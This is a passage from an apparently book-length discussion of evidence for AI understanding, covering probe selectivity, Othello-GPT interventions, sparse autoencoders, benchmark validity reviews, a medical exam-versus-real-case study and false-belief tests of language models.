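To test how well a probe can memorise labels, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe as in the real task to predict it. The activations should not encode these random labels, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

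| Probe | Real labels, % | Random labels, % | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes score about equally well on the real labels, but the large non-linear probe could memorise almost anything, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which part of a model looks most informative. Linear probes scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

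Selectivity is a kind of discriminant evidence because it shows that a probe's accuracy doesn't merely track its capacity to memorise, but it doesn't rule out much else. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, is therefore too generous in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. In the payoff example, the probe that relies on totals gets 92% on the real labels, while a probe trained on shuffled labels could get no more than about 75% on new tables. The totals probe would have a selectivity of at least about 17 points, even though it had found only totals.

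Researchers have also disputed how to build the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives each word a single label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. That gap made the method look like the least selective of those compared, although another test had suggested the opposite.

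A control is more useful when it tests a particular rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting one of a model's internal states will succeed. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of .284 for one model and .263 for another, on a scale where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For dominance, the equivalent control would shuffle labels among tables with the same total lead.

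### Changing the representation

No control can turn a probe into evidence that the model uses what the probe finds. For that, researchers need a causal intervention, in which they change an activation and check whether the output changes as predicted. For dominance, it could go like this:

1. Propose the steps the model might take. Here, L records whether A beats B in the left column, R records whether A beats B in the right column, and the model answers "yes" only if both are true.
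2. Find the activations that seem to represent R.
3. Predict what the model would answer if R changed and L didn't.
4. Change those activations, let the model finish, and compare its answer with the prediction.

Researchers can get the replacement activations from another run of the model. In the usual table, A's payoffs are 3 in the left column and 1 in the right, and B's are 2 and 0, so L and R are both true. If B's payoffs are 0 and 2 instead, L stays true but R becomes false. Copying R from the second run into the first should change the answer from "yes" to "no", while copying L should change nothing, because L is true in both. A model that compares total payoffs would have no R to copy.

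Researchers can also delete the activations (ablation), but the result is harder to interpret than that of a swap. If the model then answers wrongly, the deleted activations may have represented R, or the deletion may have damaged something more basic, such as the model's ability to read the question. With a swap, researchers can predict a particular new answer. The test is stricter if the model must also name the column that spoils dominance, because random damage is unlikely to produce the right one.

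### A board the model never saw

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses the game as a test case for understanding and points out that legality depends on discs across the board, not on any simple feature of the last move.

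Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played, such as C5 and D6, with no board or rules. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. They also trained a version without the games that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time, so it can't have relied on memorised games.

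They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Non-linear probes were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a non-linear probe might compute the board state itself. The untrained network is a useful control, but it doesn't rule this out, because training might only have made the list of moves easier to read.

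In their next experiment, Li and colleagues picked a square on the board and adjusted the model's activations until the probe's output for that square changed to a different colour. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because the model could otherwise recover the original board from activations they hadn't changed. They then compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal with that square changed, counting the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed.

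| Edited positions | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Could arise in a legal game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Could not arise in a legal game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The second row is especially convincing, because no training game could have contained those positions.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect each disc's colour, whereas Othello-GPT represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for "black", "white" and "empty". A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, and a linear probe can't compute that combination even when linear probes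 can detect both whose turn it is and whether the disc is "mine" or "yours".

This also made the edits much simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers to the activations in each layer. The average number of errors was 0.10, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

A failed probe can mean that the model breaks the problem into different steps than the researcher expected. A model might check whether A dominates B by finding A's smallest lead over B and testing whether it is positive. This always gives the same answer as comparing them in every column, but a probe for "A beats B in the right column" might find nothing.

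Othello-GPT is tiny by current standards, and the game has exact rules and no hidden information. But the result does extend to some larger models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models trained on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, learned very similar features of the board.

### A board built from local rules

Knowing that the model represents the board doesn't explain how it computes the board's state. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, suggests that the model combines many separate rules that each cover a small area. One rule applies when a player takes A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty. It shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The shift is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it.

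The model seems to identify legal moves in a similar way. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and individual units in three of the later layers detect about 75% of them almost perfectly. Other units respond mainly to how many moves have been played. These units could help because moves to edges and corners are more likely to be legal late in the game.

The report presents this as an alternative to a short, general algorithm, though it can't rule out that the model has one as well. One reader replied that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also carries out a long series of local checks, which would look like a heap of unrelated rules if a computer did them all at once. Another reader pointed out that the obvious method updates the board one move at a time, which can take 60 steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers.

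These replies seem right. Judging dominance in a two-by-two table takes two local checks, one per column, and nobody would call these checks a shortcut, because together they make up the definition. A set of local rules is a shortcut only if it departs from the definition. The units that track the move number depart from it, since the passing of time doesn't make a move legal. The rules for working out the board depart from it individually, but together they nearly always produce the right board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) still describes the model as working out the board first and the legal moves second.

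Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, from about the thirtieth move, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. Few squares are empty by then, and each is more likely to be legal, so a simpler check may be enough. But editing the model's internal board in late positions still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors on average, so the model seems to use the board alongside a quicker method.

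### When almost any algorithm fits

Interventions have a weakness of their own. Before researchers can swap R, they need a map that says which patterns of activation stand for R, and they usually find this map by training it to make the swaps work. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be as complicated as necessary, any algorithm that solves a task will match any network that solves it, under four further conditions:

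- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations can produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Activations that identify the input contain all the information needed to work out the algorithm's next step. A sufficiently complicated map can compute that step itself and then pick activations that lead to the desired output. So a network that had memorised the right verdict for every payoff table would appear to compare the columns, and would match the smallest-lead method just as well.

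Another test used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear map, it perfectly matched untrained language models, which can't do the task. It also matched two small trained models that had never learned the task, though less well. With a linear map, the match was close to perfect only after the language model was fully trained, as researchers would hope.

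The theorem doesn't guarantee that researchers can find the map from limited data, or that it will work on new inputs. In another experiment, one of the proposed algorithms stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, apparently because even the non-linear map wasn't powerful enough.

This concern applies more to Li and colleagues' Othello study than to Nanda and colleagues'. Li and colleagues used a non-linear probe to edit the model's activations, and the probe could have computed part of the board state itself. Nanda and colleagues made their edits by adding fixed vectors, which can contribute little computation of their own, so their finding strengthens the case that the model represents the board, as well as giving a simpler description of how it does so.

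Researchers who allow only linear maps, though, may miss concepts that a model encodes in other ways. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. This is reassuring, but researchers have mostly searched with linear tools. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks do encode some concepts non-linearly.

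A sensible precaution is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the model and report both results, much as Hewitt and Liang did with random labels. The researcher can also fit the map on payoff tables and test it on prose about insurance policies, where a map that fits only its training examples should fail.

### Features found without labels

Probes can find only the concepts a researcher thinks to look for, but sparse autoencoders search for concepts without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a much longer list of features, using only a few at a time. The list is longer because a model seems to store more concepts than a layer has activations, so that each activation helps represent many concepts. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and try to work out what the feature stands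 for.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. The feature reached its highest levels only for that bridge, though similar landmarks could activate it weakly. When researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

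Agreement across languages and pictures is convergent evidence, and the weaker response to other landmarks is discriminant evidence. The intervention shows that the feature can affect what the model says, but it is weaker evidence about the feature's normal role, because ten times the maximum is far above anything the model would ordinarily produce. A better test would swap this feature for another bridge's at ordinary strength and check whether the model's answers about location and colour change accordingly.

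Researchers still dispute whether such features generally correspond to concepts. Beckmann and Queloz list several known faults. Features may not generalise beyond the data that produced them, and people may misread what they stand for. One concept can split into several features, or a specific feature can absorb cases that a general one should cover. For example, a feature for strict dominance might not activate on the prisoner's dilemma because a feature for that game activates instead. Beckmann and Queloz also cite work by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders produced interpretable features from untrained networks. Researchers have proposed fixes for many of these faults, but a feature with a convincing label still needs the same controls as a probe.

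### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz argue that findings like these justify talk of understanding in language models, provided that researchers distinguish three kinds:

- *Conceptual understanding* means connecting different appearances of the same thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* means representing how things stand and, in some cases, keeping that up to date. A model that links Michael Jordan to basketball has a fixed version, and Othello-GPT's board is one that changes.
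- *Principled understanding* means having a compact procedure that covers a whole class of facts.

Their main example of the third kind is a small network that learned addition on a loop of 113 numbers, where 55 + 71 = 13 because 126 is 13 more than 113. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get the new ones right.

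Nanda and other researchers worked out how. The network turned each number a into an angle, 2πa/113, and combined the angles using standard identities such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

A full turn returns to the starting point, so the network needs no separate step for going past the end of the loop. The network did this at five frequencies and combined the results to single out the right answer. At various points in training, the researchers disabled either this mechanism or everything else to see how much each contributed.

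Large models are messier. According to Beckmann and Queloz, language models typically run many mechanisms in parallel, ranging from sound procedures to memorised text and crude shortcuts. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, for example, one mechanism estimates that the answer is around 92, while others work out that it ends in 5 or in 95. Researchers studying syllogisms found a mechanism that followed the logical form correctly, but mechanisms that responded to the sentences' plausibility could override it.

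A model's mechanisms for recall and logical reasoning are at least partly separable. Merullo and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Queloz describe, removed the weights that mattered only for particular inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning stayed largely intact.

People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people, unlike models, can override them and look for simpler explanations. This may overstate people's ability, since most people fail Wason's card task. Either way, Beckmann and Queloz are right that even broad success doesn't show whether a model relied on a general principle or on a collection of shortcuts.

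### Does this meet the causal requirement?

The first of Borsboom and colleagues' two conditions is that the attribute exists. Othello-GPT seems to meet it, at least for a narrow attribute, because it has a representation of the board and uses it. Freiesleben accepts narrow mechanisms as partial support for a causal reading, but wants robust links between internal structures and complex abilities such as reasoning.

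The second condition, that differences in the attribute cause the differences in scores, is harder to meet, even for a narrow attribute. Flipping a disc in the model's internal board changes which board the model represents, not how well it represents boards. To test the condition for strict dominance, researchers would need to weaken or strengthen the model's column-by-column comparison and check that test scores fall or rise with it, while scores on zero-sum games stay about the same.

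Parallel mechanisms complicate this further, because one can cover for another. Suppose a model contains both a comparison of columns and a shortcut based on totals. In these invented results, researchers disable one at a time:

| Working mechanisms | Correct where totals give the right answer | Correct where totals give the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 98% | 70% |
| Totals only | 97% | 4% |
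| Comparison only | 96% | 95% |

The model can apply the concept, but its answers don't reliably depend on it. On the harder tables, the comparison works very well by itself, yet the shortcut overrides it in about a quarter of cases. A researcher who looked only at the easier tables might conclude that the model hardly uses the comparison, because disabling it there lowers the score by only one point.

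A score from the easier tables would be almost useless as a measure of the comparison, since it barely changes when the comparison stops working. A score from the other tables would come much closer to what Borsboom requires. A mechanism can cause a model's scores on one test but not on another, so finding it in the model doesn't validate every test of the concept.

### Comparing models with brains

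Some researchers look for evidence of humanlike understanding by comparing a model's activations with brain activity. Many studies have found that the two correlate, but *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* reports that this correlation depends mainly on the meanings of individual words and much less on sentence structure.

*Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2026) uses sentences designed to separate the words in a sentence from the roles they play. "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment" contain the same words but give the people and the equipment different roles. Similarly, a payoff table where A has the larger total but doesn't dominate separates dominance from having the larger total.

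Thirty people read 108 such sentences in a brain scanner. The researchers calculated how similar the brain activity was for each pair of sentences, did the same for several computer models, and correlated the models' similarities with those from the brain. The sentences came in six sets. Sentences within a set shared many words, and the important comparisons were between sentences in the same set.

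| How the computer model represents a sentence | Average correlation with the brain's language areas, same-set pairs |
|---|---|
| Average of its word meanings, ignoring order | −.204 |
| Activations of five transformers, averaged | −.045 |
| Word meanings sorted by role (who did what to whom) | .070 |
| Graph of the sentence's meaning | .047 |

The negative figures mean that sentence pairs the computer model scored as more similar tended to produce less similar brain activity. The transformers did better than a simple average of word meanings but worse than the two methods that represent roles explicitly. Fodor and colleagues predicted the order of the first three before the study. Across all pairs, including those with few words in common, every method correlated positively with the brain data, so an ordinary selection of sentences would have hidden much of the problem.

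The study used fairly old transformers. The newest one it named was Llama 3, which the researchers analysed separately from the main five, and most of its layers also correlated negatively with the brain data. The researchers also reduced each sentence to a single list of numbers, which may lose information that a model uses when it answers a question. The brain data are an imperfect standard too, because a separate group's ratings of how similar the sentences were in meaning had almost no correlation with brain activity on the same-set pairs.

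When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the same pairs, its ratings correlated with people's at .838, higher than those from any other method they tried. The role-based method also relied on GPT-4, to identify who did what to whom. Fodor and colleagues accept that transformers encode this information and conclude only that transformers organise it differently from the brain.

That conclusion is evidence against the claim that these models represent sentences as people do, but much weaker evidence against the claim that they understand who brought what to whom. A model could judge dominance by finding A's smallest lead, and a student could do it by checking each column in turn, and both would give the right answer for the right reason.

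## How much evidence each strength of claim needs

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) give a general rule in *Measurement to Meaning* that the wider the gap between what researchers measured and what they claim, the more evidence they need. For example, a difference between a model's method and a student's matters a great deal to someone who claims that models think like people, but very little to someone who wants a model to mark homework.

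### From a score to a claim

Salaudeen and colleagues first ask whether a claim is about a criterion, which researchers can measure directly, or a construct. The share of questions from a particular linear algebra textbook that a model gets right is a criterion, while mathematical reasoning is a construct. They then ask whether the researchers measured what the claim is about. If not, the score may predict it directly, or the argument may rely on a construct, as when someone infers from contest results that a model reasons well and must therefore be good at algebra.

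Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One person concludes that it can also answer textbook questions on linear algebra, and another that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. They find the first conclusion reasonable, because they think Olympiad problems often involve undergraduate techniques. They find the second much weaker, because human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking.

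Their defence of the textbook claim is doubtful. The Olympiad is a contest for school pupils, and a contestant can win a gold medal without knowing any linear algebra. But anyone who doubts the claim can give the system the textbook's questions and count the right answers. The claim about expert reasoning has no such direct check, which better explains why it needs more support.

Salaudeen and colleagues also apply the framework to GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To claim that a model can answer such questions, researchers must show that the items cover the subjects and that the result holds in other settings. To claim that it can answer scientific questions generally, they also need evidence that GPQA scores predict other results, such as marks in real graduate exams. To claim general reasoning, they must also separate reasoning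 from specialist knowledge and memory. Salaudeen and colleagues found that the paper introducing GPQA had not met the added requirement for either of the two broader claims, but they think the scores can support the first claim.

### Four claims about strict dominance

The framework doesn't specify how much evidence a gap of a given size requires. The scale below applies the framework to strict dominance, together with Campbell and Fiske's matrix criteria and Borsboom's requirement of a cause. The scale is a synthesis, not an established standard, and researchers have not agreed on a threshold for any of the four claims.

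| Claim | Convergent evidence | Discriminant evidence | Rival explanation to exclude | Result that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers items like these | Two new sets of items from the same source give similar scores | The score is well above what a constant answer would earn | Luck, or recall of published items | A much lower score on new items |
| It applies the concept reliably within game theory | It can judge, construct and explain cases of dominance, in tables and in prose | It is right where totals or a similar concept would give a different answer | Shortcuts and textbook verdicts | A type of game that it consistently gets wrong |
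| It has a capacity specific to dominance that carries across domains | Training on dominance in one domain improves it in others | The same training does little for zero-sum games | General ability, or a separate routine for each domain | Training on dominance helps zero-sum games just as much, or helps in only one domain |
| An internal representation that plays the concept's role produces its answers | Probes, swapped activations and ordinary answers all fit the same account | The swaps leave answers about zero-sum games alone, and the method fails on an untrained copy | The information is present but the model doesn't use it | Changing the representation doesn't change the answers as predicted |

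A claim about "items like these" can be true even if the model uses a shortcut. For example, a model that answers "yes" only when A's total lead is large, like the probe that relied on totals, can get about 92% of random two-by-two tables right without comparing the columns. Even a perfect score on 100 items doesn't show that a model is always right, because a model that gets 3% of items wrong has about a 5% chance of answering all 100 correctly.

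More items of the same kind will not show which rule the model follows. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Until that date, every emerald examined is both green and grue, so the observations fit both descriptions equally well. Similarly, right answers on easy tables fit both "compares the columns" and "looks for a large total lead". Only tables on which these rules give different answers can distinguish them.

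Anyone who claims that a model applies dominance reliably within game theory therefore needs such tables. They should also test a neighbouring concept, such as weak dominance, which requires only that A's payoff is never lower than B's and is higher at least once. If A's payoffs are 3 and 1 and B's are 2 and 1, A dominates B weakly but not strictly. Occasional errors wouldn't defeat the claim, but it would fail if the model said "strictly" whenever two payoffs tied, because the model would be using the wrong concept. How often a model must be right to count as reliable depends on what people will use it for.

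Agreement between methods is not enough on its own, because the methods can share a mistake. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons*, describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and judged how attracted the daters were. Their ratings correlated with each other at .21 to .35, but at only about .12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both apparently took negative wording as a sign of rejection, although it weakly predicted attraction in these transcripts.

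Better models tend to be better at everything, so the best evidence for a capacity specific to dominance would come from training copies of one model and testing them in several domains. But a model may not need a specific capacity to understand dominance. If it worked out every case from the definition by general reasoning, the claim that it has a specific capacity would be false, but few teachers would say it didn't understand.

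The claim about an internal representation does not automatically include the other three. A ten-line computer program that compares two columns contains the right mechanism, and changing its variables would change its answers as predicted. But it could not compare two insurance policies described in prose. For this to be the strongest claim, researchers have to show that the same representation produces the model's answers across tables, prose and other domains.

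### Joining evidence from different studies

No single study is likely to cover all of this, so researchers will have to combine several. Reynolds warns that two well-supported inferences do not always support a third. Suppose one team finds a column-by-column mechanism in a small downloadable model, and another shows that a large commercial model recognises dominance in insurance policies. Both may be right, but their findings don't establish what produces the commercial model's answers. Reynolds recommends checking whether the studies match in the system tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period.

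Legal research software shows how the argument can fail in practice. Vendors advertised some tools as free of hallucinations (false or invented statements) because the tools retrieved real documents before answering. To support that claim, the vendors needed evidence about the answers themselves. Reynolds cites a later evaluation that found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

### Who has to prove what

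Sceptics usually place the burden of proof on people who say that a model understands. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives their main reason, which is that very different systems can produce the same output, so good answers are only one part of the evidence for a humanlike competence. It proposes building systems that clearly lack the competence to see whether they can match the model's score. This is a useful check on a dominance test. If a program that looks only at totals can match the model's score, that score can't show that the model does anything better.

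The claim that a model doesn't understand dominance also needs evidence. In the case of reasoning, Długosz and colleagues want the same statistical care from people who deny the ability as from people who assert it. It seems fair to put the burden on whoever makes the claim. If neither side has met it, researchers should say that the question is open.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) explain why a failed test may be weak evidence that a model lacks competence. In one study they discuss, Hu and Frank asked models which was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Models often did better when the researchers skipped the question and compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The question had added a second task, making an explicit judgement about grammar. Too little computation can also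 hide an ability. One experimental model filled a gap in a sentence wrongly after a few internal steps and correctly after more.

Unequal test conditions can reverse a comparison between models and people. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people outperformed language models on sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. A model taking a dominance test should get the same explanation and practice questions that students get.

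A model's defender could use this argument to excuse every failure, so they should name the obstacle and test the model again without it. If they blame the layout of the table and the model still fails when the payoffs are in plain sentences, they need to drop that excuse.

Researchers also risk setting a standard that people would fail. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation", judging other minds against an exaggerated picture of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting near-perfect grammar from a model while ignoring people's slips. One safeguard is to give the dominance test to people who teach game theory. If a third of them fail, a model's failure is weak evidence that it doesn't understand.

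Equal scores still don't always justify equal confidence, because a model may have shortcuts that no teacher uses. Asking more of the model is reasonable when the extra test targets a particular shortcut, but less so when understanding is denied only because nobody has found the right internal representation, since teachers don't inspect students' brains either. Freiesleben puts the burden of proof on researchers who want to interpret capabilities causally, but that burden applies to claims about internal representations, not to every claim of understanding.

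How much evidence a claim needs also depends on the consequences of a mistake. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend strict conditions and independent replication for a claim about reasoning in medical triage, and lighter evidence for one about puzzle games. That makes sense as advice on whether to use a model, but as Cizek argued, that question is separate from what the model's score means.

### What benchmark papers report

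Most published benchmarks fall well short of these standards. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark. The papers came from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| What the paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the phenomenon it measured | 78.2% |
| Chose at least some items by random sampling | 17.1% |
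| Used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results | 16.0% |
| Offered evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks of similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| Included a human baseline | 32.4% |

Experts dispute 47.8% of the definitions, so only about 41% of all the papers had a widely accepted one. The 53.4% is generous because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better.

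Easily obtained data made up the whole sample in 12.3% of the papers and part of it in another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it won't predict how the model handles larger numbers.

They make eight recommendations:

1. Define the phenomenon, and say what the definition leaves out.
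2. Measure only that phenomenon, and test separately for the effects of answer format and other skills.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of the task.
4. Explain the limitations of any dataset the benchmark reuses, and compare results with the original.
5. Prepare for contamination, for instance by keeping some items private.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors to see whether they come from the phenomenon or from something else.
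8. Justify the benchmark's validity, including the choice of tasks and scoring.

Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K and conclude that the benchmark is generally valid for school mathematics but less clearly related to logical reasoning. The list should also include a recommendation that researchers state in advance which result would count against their claim, because otherwise they can explain away a bad result.

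The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was .524, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Practice may have changed since 2024, but the newer evidence is narrow. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) audited papers from 2024 to 2026 that used a language model to score and compare AI systems. Of the eligible papers, about 46% reported uncertainty and about 20% reported replication. These figures don't show an improvement on 16.0%, because the two reviews covered different kinds of paper.

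The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) renamed its datasets and benchmarks track "Evaluations & Datasets". It now asks authors to explain which claims a dataset supports, under what assumptions and with what limitations, and tells reviewers to check this. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidelines. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". In another NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend statistical models that estimate each item's difficulty as well as the score's uncertainty.

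### Checking exam answers against patients

Medicine offers a way to check scores against practice, because hospitals keep records of real cases. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, studied MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. They matched each question to ten patients whose doctors' notes listed the same drug or diagnosis in the treatment plan. They then tested seven models on both the questions and the cases. These are the results for four of them:

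| Model | Exam questions right | Real cases right | Real cases right, if exam answer was right | Real cases right, if exam answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLLama | 75% | 36% | 45% | about 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | about 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | about 18% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | about 39% |

The last column follows from the other three. For PMY MedLLama, it is (.36 − .75 × .45) / .25 = .09.

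It is fairer to compare the fourth column with the fifth than with the third, because the third includes the cases where the exam answer was right. Alaa and colleagues compared it with the third and concluded that a right exam answer adds little. The difference between the fourth and fifth columns is only about 3 points for GPT-4, so a right exam answer is almost no help in predicting whether it will get the matching case right. The difference is about 36 points for PMY MedLLama, and at least 17 for five of the seven models. For most of these models, the exam therefore predicts which cases they will get right better than Alaa and colleagues suggest, although even a model that answers the exam question correctly usually has less than an even chance of getting the matching case right.

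The exam is much worse at ranking the models. Across all seven, the correlation between exam scores and real-case scores is about zero. A hospital that chose by exam score would have picked PMY MedLLama instead of Llama 3, which did best on the real cases. However, the sample is only seven models, all of them old, and GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real notes, which probably lowered its score.

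The real cases are also an imperfect measure of medical knowledge. Two patients can receive the same drug for different reasons, so a case may require knowledge that the matching exam question did not test. The notes also contain many irrelevant details, and the models had no answer options. Giving the models the exam's answer options along with the notes would show how much of the drop came from the format.

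## The concept of false belief tested by every method

Researchers have to combine several indirect methods to test whether a model understands belief, because nobody keeps records of what people believe. Hospital records, by contrast, let them check a model's exam answers against real cases. Researchers have combined methods most fully for false belief, the idea that a person can believe something untrue and act on it. Psychologists treat it as part of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think, want and feel. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) covers 58 papers on theory of mind in machines and reports that most of the work so far used false-belief tests.

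### Sally's marble

In the classic task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child then has to say where Sally will look for it when she comes back, and the right answer is the basket.

The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced this kind of story in 1983. It works for young children because a child who has followed the story knows that the marble is in the box. Children who answer from their own knowledge say "box", so those who say "basket" seem to have used what Sally believes instead. The tester also asks where the marble really is, to check that the child followed the story.

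The right answer depends on what information has reached Sally. If she watches through a window as Anne moves the marble, or Anne phones to tell her about the move and Sally believes her, she will look in the box, even though the marble has moved in exactly the same way. A model that understands false belief should change its answer in these cases too.

### Forty tasks with controls

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) tested 11 language models on 20 new stories about moved objects and 20 about misleading labels. In one of the label stories, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam reads the label without looking inside, then phones a friend to say what she has found. The model has to complete Sam's sentence.

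Psychologists had pointed out that a child can pass such tasks by assuming that the character must be wrong. Kosinski therefore added three versions of each story in which the character's belief is true. In one, Sam looks inside the bag. In another, the label is correct. In the third, a cousin tells her about the popcorn and she believes it. The original and these three versions each had a reversed form, with the popcorn and the chocolate swapped. Each of the eight stories came with one question about the facts and one about Sam's belief, and a model solved the task only if it got all 16 right.

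GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, which Kosinski compares to the performance of six-year-olds. GPT-3.5 and the slightly older GPT-3-davinci-003 each solved 20%. Without the controls, GPT-3-davinci-003 had solved 60%.

Under this strict scoring rule, a model that always assumed Sam believed the label would answer 12 of each task's 16 questions correctly but solve no tasks. If a model's errors were independent, it would have to answer just over 98% of the questions correctly to solve 75% of the tasks, and about 90% to solve 20%. Studies of children usually score them more leniently, so the comparison with six-year-olds probably understates GPT-4's accuracy.

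Across the 11 models, scores on the two kinds of story correlated at .98. Kosinski suggests that a single ability, such as detecting false beliefs, may explain performance on both. But most of the models scored zero on both, and the few that did better were newer and larger, so general ability could explain the correlation.

### Eight small changes

An early version of Kosinski's study reported much higher scores, because it had no true-belief controls. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took two of its stories and made four changes to each. Every change should have stopped the character from holding the false belief, or at least removed the reason for it. GPT-3.5, the best model in the early version, still gave the old answer each time:

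| Change to the story | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag, and she believes it | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's two containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | 97% |
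| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

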